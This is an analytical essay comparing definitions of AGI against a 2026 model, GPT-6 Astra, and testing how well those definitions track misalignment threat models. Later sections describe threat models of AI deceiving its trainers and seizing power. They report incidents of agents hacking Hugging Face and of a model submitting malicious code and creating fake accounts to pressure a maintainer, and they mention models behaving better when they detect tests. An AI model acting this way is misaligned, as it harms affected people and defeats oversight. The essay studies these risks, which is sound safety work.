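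There is a reasonable case for each harness. A person who plays these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so preserving the model's reasoning makes its conditions more like a person's. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. If a contract had set the threshold at 80% without naming a harness, each side could have quoted an official score to support its position.

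ARC Prize also counted how many actions Astra needed. Before launching the test, it tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so the typical person who attempted it may have done worse. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI learned to finish the games.

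ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover a small part of that. Their rules are fixed and their goals are well defined, unlike those of most real problems. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its refusal is more credible than if it had pointed out the test's limits only after Astra passed.

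### Strong in mathematics, weaker at office work

Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, though that was more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with other AI models, so they can't show whether it is better than people. In those tables, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall in Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because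 of its general abilities should therefore be ready to say the same of Fable 5.1.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that everything Astra did for him was something he could have done himself, though Astra did it faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. Matching Goertzel at greater speed would be impressive under a definition that compares AI with workers, but it counts for less under one that requires originality.

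### How often it has to succeed

Whether a system counts as able to do a task also depends on how reliably it has to succeed. The research organisation METR measures this with time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to predict how often an AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time. This length is a measure of difficulty, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

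The curve has roughly this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, *t* is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*), so requiring more reliability always shortens the horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately.

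Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows a similar drop, from at least 16 hours at 50% to a little over three hours at 80%, according to the newsletter Every. Huxiu reports a steeper drop for GPT-6, from 12 hours to 70 minutes, but those figures probably belong to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The interval is wide because the test had few very long tasks and the model could do most of the others.

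In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) summarises a report by The Information that Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it was 50%, and Astra's horizon shrinks by the same factor of five to ten as the other models', its 80% horizon would be four to eight hours. People could then use the same test to claim either that Astra does a week's work or that it does a day's work at most.

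A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them.

The horizons are also limited as evidence of whether AI can do people's jobs, because METR's tasks come mostly from software and their difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking a person 30 minutes were nearly as easy for AI as those taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

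Work without a clear right answer is harder still. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update had models design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with records of real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI recorded and 41 times longer than Google's.

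None of OpenAI's charter, OpenAI's ladder or Google DeepMind's levels includes a required success rate. An employer who needs work done correctly 80% of the time and a researcher who accepts 50% could therefore apply any one of them to Astra and reach different conclusions.

### Whose results count

Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model, not Astra, found the proof. Astra then put the proof into a form a computer could check and verified it.

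Whether this result counts depends on what the speaker calls AGI. The proof is strong evidence about what OpenAI has built, so it would support a claim that the company had reached AGI. It is much weaker evidence about Astra, because turning a finished proof into formal steps is a different skill from discovering one. Huang's "AGI has arrived" didn't name a system, so he could count the best result from any system.

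Combining results in this way can describe a system that doesn't exist. A country's Olympic team may include the world's fastest runner and the world's strongest weightlifter, but no athlete who is both. If OpenAI offered Astra and the internal model as one product that sent each task to whichever model was better at it, that product would have both sets of abilities. Google DeepMind's 2026 protocol would test such a product as a whole. A definition that rates individual models would count only each model's own results.

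Astra's tools raise the same question. In one set of ARC-AGI-3 runs, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people it tested had no such tools.

Astra deserves at least partial credit for some mathematical work. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186.

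### A verdict under each definition

The table shows how Astra measures up to each definition, based on public evidence. ARC Prize and Forrester, a business research firm, published their own verdicts on Astra. The other verdicts are interpretations, and someone who read the definitions differently could dispute them.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Evidence used | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
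| OpenAI's charter | Undecided (reading) | Passed about 21% of Remote Labor Index projects | An agreed sample of work, and a comparison with professionals across it |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract, October 2025 terms | Not triggered (reading) | Brockman gave only a personal opinion | A formal declaration and the panel's agreement |
| OpenAI's five stages | Stage four on the shortest wording (reading) | Helped to improve a result on prime numbers | A test of running an organisation |
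| Levels of AGI, 2023 | At least Emerging, possibly Competent (reading) | Very strong mathematics, good software engineering | Percentiles among skilled adults, and a meaning for "most" |
| Google DeepMind's 2026 protocol | None, because it sets no threshold | Beat the median player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Scores on all ten faculties |
| The 2025 test battery | Probably below 100% (reading) | Relies on notes to keep what it learns | A full score |
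| ARC Prize's definition | Not declared AGI (published) | 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Evidence that it can learn any human skill efficiently |
| Forrester's first stage | Met (published) | Tool-building and learning during the ARC-AGI-3 games | Reliable collaboration, and learning that lasts |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown (reading) | Checked a difficult proof, learned unfamiliar games | Success on at least eight of the ten |

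Whether Astra meets the charter's definition is undecided because its best-known result on paid work is poor, and OpenAI has not published its score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work, on which earlier models such as GPT-5.5 did well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* described the omission as odd when OpenAI's president was announcing an AGI era. Astra would probably do well on GDPval too, but that wouldn't settle whether the test is a fair sample of the economy.

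"Highly autonomous" is also hard to apply. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user changing careers wanted a website for job applications. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and delivered one, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into. Asking made Astra less autonomous in the literal sense, although a good employee would also have asked.

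On the five-stage ladder, Astra appears to meet even the "several days" version of stage three. Huxiu reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who had early access, found that it could work on one project for days. Stage five has no comparable evidence. Huxiu mentions a small San Francisco shop that lost $62,000 in its first four months with an AI running it alone. Astra had been out for only a week by then, so older models must have made nearly all of the shop's decisions.

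The possible Competent rating on the 2023 levels is the least certain of these readings. Astra is far better than the median mathematician at solving difficult problems with definite answers, and it may well outperform the median skilled adult on more than half of all mental tasks. But "most" tasks in the definition may mean nine in ten, and ARC Prize's baseline comes from ordinary members of the public, so it can't be used to rank Astra among skilled people.

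Memory is Astra's main obstacle on the battery. Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but the battery's memory tests begin a new session and disable external tools. Under these rules, whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in a scratchpad can change its score by up to ten points out of 100. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman called this distinction a detail, provided the system could learn and adapt.

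### Three published responses

The AGI Society, which supports research on AGI, noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had stated a definition, test or threshold. It then compared Astra with many proposed tests, including Turing's conversation test, AI researcher Nils Nilsson's test of whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for, and Steve Wozniak's test of whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

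The comparison shows how many tests Astra's supporters and critics could have chosen, but without a rule for combining the results, it doesn't establish whether Astra is AGI. Some of the evidence also wasn't about Astra. For Turing's test, for instance, the society relied on results from earlier GPT models. It is reasonable to infer that a newer model would converse at least as well, but the society warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. It also acknowledged that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed measures.

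Forrester was much more confident. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that critics keep moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, and that Astra meets criteria the firm wrote in August 2025. Those criteria describe AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. Forrester expected AGI to arrive in stages, beginning with "competent" AGI.

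Publishing criteria in advance is good practice, since nobody could have written them to fit Astra. But Forrester's first stage only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", while its general definition requires autonomy across domains. A system can therefore reach the first stage of AGI without being AGI by the firm's own definition. The first stage also requires the system to carry out related tasks over several days, but Forrester's assessment cites no evidence that Astra does this.

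The evidence Forrester does cite is narrow. It credits Astra with tool-building because Astra wrote its own software during the ARC-AGI-3 games when ARC Prize gave it somewhere to run code. It also credits Astra with self-learning, but says the learning "dies with the run". It calls collaboration "the thin leg" because current models can clarify a goal but don't build up the shared understanding a colleague would. These are sensible descriptions of what Astra can and can't do, and most of the disagreement is over whether to call the result AGI.

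Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. He objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and described the post as "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester quotes him. Marcus was one of 33 people who wrote the 2025 battery, but he pointed instead to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet about AI in 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus and Brundage regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, because the tasks differ so much.

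Forrester accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to tasks that look more like superintelligence. This is partly fair, since very few well-educated adults, the battery's informal standard, could write a prize-winning book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on their list of tasks in 2024, before the battery existed, so Marcus didn't invent the list to exclude Astra. Astra probably falls short of 100% on the battery too, so he wasn't abandoning a test it had passed.

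Marcus's choice shows that signing a definition doesn't oblige anyone to use it. People who sign a scientific paper agree that its definition is worth proposing, but they can still prefer another or change their minds. If a later system scored 100% on the battery but managed only five of the ten tasks, Marcus could say that it wasn't AGI and his co-authors could disagree, and neither would be breaking a commitment.

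The bet commits him more firmly than the paper does, because it has a deadline and one side must lose. The ten tasks may therefore be a more natural standard for him to cite, but he and Brundage will still have to agree on whether a book written by a machine is good enough for a Pulitzer.

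## How well the definitions track what misalignment threat models require

Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had settled a narrower question than whether Astra was AGI, but a misaligned AI with that ability could do serious damage even if nobody would call it AGI.

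A definition of AGI can serve as a warning of danger from misalignment only if systems meet it at about the same time as they gain the abilities that threat models describe.

### Six abilities that recur

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews well-known threat models in which an AI seeks power against its developers' wishes. In Ajeya Cotra's 2022 threat model, an AI realises that it is in training, behaves well to win trust, and seizes power after deployment. Joe Carlsmith's threat model concerns systems that combine advanced capabilities with planning and "strategic awareness", roughly an understanding of what power would let them do. Anthony Aguirre warns about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

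Two broad surveys, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August), list the abilities more concretely. Six abilities recur across these sources.

| Prerequisite | What a misaligned AI could use it for | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding its own situation | Telling a test from real use | Cotra's threat model; *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
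| Planning over long periods | Pursuing a goal for weeks despite obstacles | Carlsmith's threat model; *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Persuading or deceiving people | Hiding its actions, or getting people to help | Both surveys |
| Breaking into computer systems | Gaining access, or stopping people from regaining control | Both surveys |
| Sustaining itself without help | Copying itself and paying for computers after a shutdown | Both surveys |
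| Automating AI research | Building more capable successors | Both surveys |

The first three overlap. According to *AI Deception* (2025), to deceive, a system has to recognise an opportunity, plan how to use it, and carry out the plan. A model will struggle to choose the right moment to lie if it can't tell when people are watching it.

These are abilities, which a system can have without using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the inclination to undermine human control, and a setting that provides the opportunity, as separate conditions for catastrophe. Definitions of AGI cover only ability, so meeting one could show at most that a system would be dangerous if it were misaligned.

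### Two questions to ask of each definition

A government that wants to use a definition of AGI as a safety alarm needs to know whether a system that reaches the level must have a given prerequisite for a misalignment threat, and whether a system below the level must lack it. A definition can raise a false alarm about a system without the prerequisite, or miss a system that has it. Missing one is worse, because the developer may take fewer precautions with a system that "isn't AGI yet".

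The table applies both questions to the main definitions. Most of the definitions are too vague for firm answers, so the answers given are interpretations.

| Definition | What a system must have if it crosses the level | What it must lack if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Long-term planning, if "highly autonomous" means running a whole job | Nothing on the list |
| $100 billion in profit | Nothing on the list | Nothing on the list |
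| OpenAI's stage three, agents | The ability to act for several days, on Bloomberg's wording | Much of long-term planning |
| OpenAI's stage five, organizations | Long-term planning, and perhaps much of what it needs to sustain itself | Nothing on the list |
| Competent AGI | Nothing for certain | Nothing on the list |
| Exceptional AGI | Probably most of the list, but no particular item for certain | Nothing on the list |
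| Google DeepMind's 2026 protocol | No level to cross, though the profile covers planning and social cognition | No level to fall short of |
| The 2025 test battery, at 100% | Short-term planning and an understanding of what others believe | Nothing on the list |

A system could outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", as the charter requires, and still be useless at testing computer security or doing AI research, because the people who do those jobs make up a tiny share of any economy. Levels of AGI has the same weakness because it also uses the word "most". A system at the 99th percentile on nine tasks in ten could meet its definition even if the tenth, where it falls short, is hacking.

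Hendrycks and colleagues' battery has no tasks for hacking or persuasion, and none that tests whether a model can recognise that it is a model. It spreads social skills over several domains. For example, recognising a facial expression counts towards vision, and working out what someone believes counts towards reasoning. A liar needs both skills, but a system could have them and still be bad at persuading people.

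The right-hand column is more worrying. Astra probably scores below 100% on the battery, yet OpenAI gives it the highest rating for cybersecurity, so a score below 100% doesn't rule out a dangerous level of hacking. Whether Astra meets the other definitions is disputed, but they have the same problem, because a model that did nothing well except break into computers would be below AGI on any of them.

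OpenAI's third stage tracks the threat models better because it consists of a single ability, which is to keep taking actions for several days. A system that can't do this probably can't carry out a plan that takes months, though a fast system might not need that long.

### Peaks and averages

A threat model typically requires a few abilities at high strength and is indifferent to the rest, whereas definitions of AGI reward breadth. Suppose that a particular route to catastrophe requires a score of at least 80 for hacking, 70 for planning and 70 for self-maintenance, on some common scale. A system can follow that route only if it meets every requirement. Its margin is

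*margin* = smallest of (*x*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is its score for each required ability and *t*ᵢ is the score required. The route is open when the margin is zero or more.

One system scores 95, 80 and 75 on the three required abilities and 20 on seven others, such as drawing and music. Its average is 39 and its margin is 5, so it can follow the route. A second system scores 75 on all ten. Its average of 75 makes it look much closer to AGI, but it can't follow the route because it isn't good enough at hacking, which gives it a margin of −5.

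The first system needs to meet the requirements of only one threat model. If several threat models have different requirements, the largest margin over those requirements matters, so testers would have to check each threat model. Neither an average over all ten abilities nor a count of the abilities that reach the human median can replace those checks.

Real threat models are more complicated than this. A system that is very good at persuasion may not need to hack, because it can persuade someone to give it the password. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine their findings on separate properties into one estimate because nobody has a validated model of how the properties work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that experts disagree about which combination of abilities, and at what level, would be enough. These uncertainties make the margin impossible to calculate today,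 but they don't justify using the average instead.

"Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues partly anticipates the problem. It warns that the order in which a system acquires skills may affect safety, for example if it learns a lot of chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. The paper's scale would record both skills, but the overall level would not show which came first.

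### What the definitions' authors expected

Morris and colleagues pair their levels of AGI with six levels of autonomy, which describe how people use a system. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower level.

| Autonomy level | Role of the AI | Level of AI likely to make it practical | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | – |
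| 1 | Tool | Competent narrow AI | People lose skills |
| 2 | Consultant | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3 | Collaborator | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | People treat AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4 | Expert | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5 | Agent | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment appears only in the last row of Morris and colleagues' table. They expect many of the most extreme risks to emerge at Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, when a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them. Below Expert AGI, they think risks will probably come more from what people do with AI than from the AI itself.

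Separating autonomy from ability is useful, because the same model is more dangerous with a bank account and no supervisor than in a chat window. The expectation that autonomy would follow ability has held up less well. By 2026, companies were letting agents work unsupervised for long periods, though nobody had shown that any system was even Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues partly allow for this, writing that a system with uneven abilities may get more autonomy on the tasks it does best. But their fifth level of autonomy describes an AI that can act as people intend without constant oversight, and a company may give that much freedom to an agent that hasn't been shown to do so.

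Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses the same scale, and Legg and Allan Dafoe helped write both papers. Shah and colleagues choose Exceptional AGI as the kind of system to prepare for, but only as an illustration. They explain that no single level can mark the start of the risks, because different abilities make different severe harms possible. For instance, tools for scanning networks would make it easier for a misaligned AI to copy itself out of a company's computers.

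The target mainly determines what the plan leaves for later. The plan covers AI that speeds up AI research in the way human researchers do, but postpones superintelligence and "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it learns during use. It postpones goal drift partly because AI seemed poor at learning radically new things on the spot, a skill that Shah and colleagues thought the ARC-AGI puzzles tested. Astra has since nearly solved the third version of the puzzles, at least in one harness. That result weakens this reason for postponing the problem, though it doesn't show that Astra's goals drift. Shah and colleagues had recommended monitoring this learning ability, and a system's overall AGI level would be a poor guide to it.

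Hendrycks and colleagues go furthest in separating danger from AGI. They list several types of AI that could arrive before or after it, including three that match prerequisites closely:

- Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids.
- Self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
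- Recursive AI can do all the research and development needed to create markedly more advanced AI, without human input.

The list also includes superintelligence, AI that could create a pandemic, and AI that makes human labour obsolete. So the paper that introduces the battery doesn't present a low score as evidence of safety.

They don't provide tests for these other types, and some of the wording would be hard to test. No experiment can last long enough to show that a system operates "indefinitely". An AI that did 95% of the work of building its successor would not count as recursive AI, although it might already have sped up research enormously. These definitions describe fully developed dangers, so a developer who wants early warning needs lower thresholds.

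### Thresholds for a single ability

AI companies' safety frameworks set such thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" level, and a model can reach either level in one area without reaching it in the others. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly sets "critical capability levels" for severe threats, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some areas.

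A hacking threshold does much better on both of the earlier questions than a definition of AGI does. But OpenAI's three areas include only two of the six prerequisites. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that concealing abilities, evading safeguards, self-replication and preventing shutdown are "research" categories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company put risks there when it understood them poorly or lacked good ways to test for them. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely, a change that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

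Astra's rating shows how a threshold works in practice. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many critical systems that are hardened (given extra protection against attack). It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence:

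- Astra scored 100% on a public test that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that training data had inflated the score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different one and used that.
- OpenAI built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.
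- Experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release.
- In a similar experiment, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.
- Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

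Someone could accept all of this and still dispute the rating. OpenAI's experts describe their targets as hardened, while Irregular's finding suggests that the best-protected systems held out. The framework also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI made the decision itself. The threshold therefore has some of the same gaps as a definition of AGI.

The gaps did less harm here because OpenAI acted before it was certain. In August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it strengthened its protections while testing continued. People can often agree more easily that something can't be ruled out than that it has happened. A mistaken alarm also does relatively little harm, mainly some delay and extra monitoring, whereas a mistaken declaration of AGI under the old Microsoft contract could have cost one side billions.

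OpenAI's approach to biology is cautious in the same way. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly but refused to answer many others. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%, above the 80% threshold. For some harder biological tests, the company set preliminary thresholds, which it describes as indicative, partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra fell below all of these thresholds, so its biology rating is High rather than Critical.

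In AI self-improvement, Astra didn't even reach the High level. It scored 78% on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, below the company's indicative threshold. That same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its target of an AI research intern. Both can be true, because an AI intern can be useful without speeding up research dangerously, so we can't infer much about a specific risk from a job title.

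OpenAI also warns that its results are only a lower bound, because a model might do more with better prompts, more time or different tools. A score below a threshold is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a score above it is that the model has it, even when the test covers exactly the right ability.

### Tests for the other prerequisites

The abilities that OpenAI left as research topics are hard to measure. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control. The studies mostly tested models released before mid-2025. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced results that would apply outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last point, usually because its setting was too artificial.

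The evidence was strongest for strategic deception, which several experiments had demonstrated, though Uuk and colleagues still rated it only "weakly plausible". The two available studies on self-replication had conflicting results. Ratings for situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and where it is, ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible", depending on how strict the raters were. Situational awareness is difficult to assess partly because a model may know facts about itself only because it memorised them in training.

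The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more confident about situational awareness, and says that models now regularly recognise prompts as tests. The two sources partly address different abilities, because a model can notice that a scenario looks fake without knowing much about itself. Noticing this is enough to make its behaviour in the test misleading.

Self-sufficiency is difficult to test as a whole because nobody wants to let a model copy itself across the internet. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) instead combines success rates on the separate steps. Suppose there are five steps, including getting money, passing an identity check and renting a computer, and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five 59% of the time. If it can never pass the identity check, it never completes the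 chain, but its average success rate across the steps is still 72%. Averages can therefore be misleading even within a single prerequisite. The calculation also assumes one attempt at each step, but a real system could try again or pay a person to pass the check.

The same framework treats knowing about computer security, solving practice challenges, and writing attacks that work as separate abilities. This is useful because many people who could pass a written exam on attacks could not write one that works.

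### Two sets of incidents in 2026

AI agents had used some of these abilities outside the laboratory before Astra came out. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most from May or June.

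The second example comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. In replays, telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test didn't make it attack less often.

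These events involved deceiving people and hacking, two of the six prerequisites. Months later, prominent researchers and executives still disagreed about whether AGI existed, so anyone who had waited for them to agree before taking precautions would have been too late.

The incidents don't show that these systems could have escaped human control permanently. In both the Hugging Face case and the UK test, people had asked the models to do hacking tasks, and the UK test ran with internet access and without cyber safeguards. Neither case required a system to support itself or carry out a plan for months.

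Ability and inclination need separate tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of tests. Astra is much better at hacking but never tried. That is encouraging, though models may behave better when they detect a test. OpenAI notes this limitation, and the UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often wrote that they were being tested.

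### The case for general levels

The most severe scenarios probably require broad competence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that an AI would have to combine several abilities "in sequence, over extended time periods, and in real-world environments". It would meet problems it had not been prepared for, such as a supplier that stops answering or a power cut at a data centre. An AI that is brilliant at hacking but can't handle such problems could cause a disaster, though it would struggle to stay in control afterwards. Aguirre's threat model includes generality as one of its components.

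Both surveys concluded that AI systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control. One reason the February report gave was that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, which is already less true. Its point about combining abilities doesn't depend on those failures and is a good reason to keep paying attention to general levels.

A misaligned AI might not need all this breadth itself before people lose the chance to stop it. It could make up for a weakness by hiring people, using other software or, as Shah and colleagues suggest, recruiting someone with bad intentions. If it could automate AI research, it might build a successor with the abilities it lacked. In these cases the dangerous period would begin while the system was still well below AGI on most definitions.

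General weakness can still provide some reassurance. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" argument, in which a developer shows that a system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought the argument was appropriate for the models of early 2025 but might soon stop working. A specific weakness usually supports such an argument better than a low overall score does. For example, GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage was a reason to doubt that it could pursue a secret plan for months, unless it could keep notes somewhere.

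General levels are more useful at the top of the scale. If a system performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on nearly every mental task, people should assume that it can plan, deceive and hack, even if no one has tested each ability. A low or disputed level doesn't justify assuming that a system lacks these abilities, so developers still have to test for each one directly.
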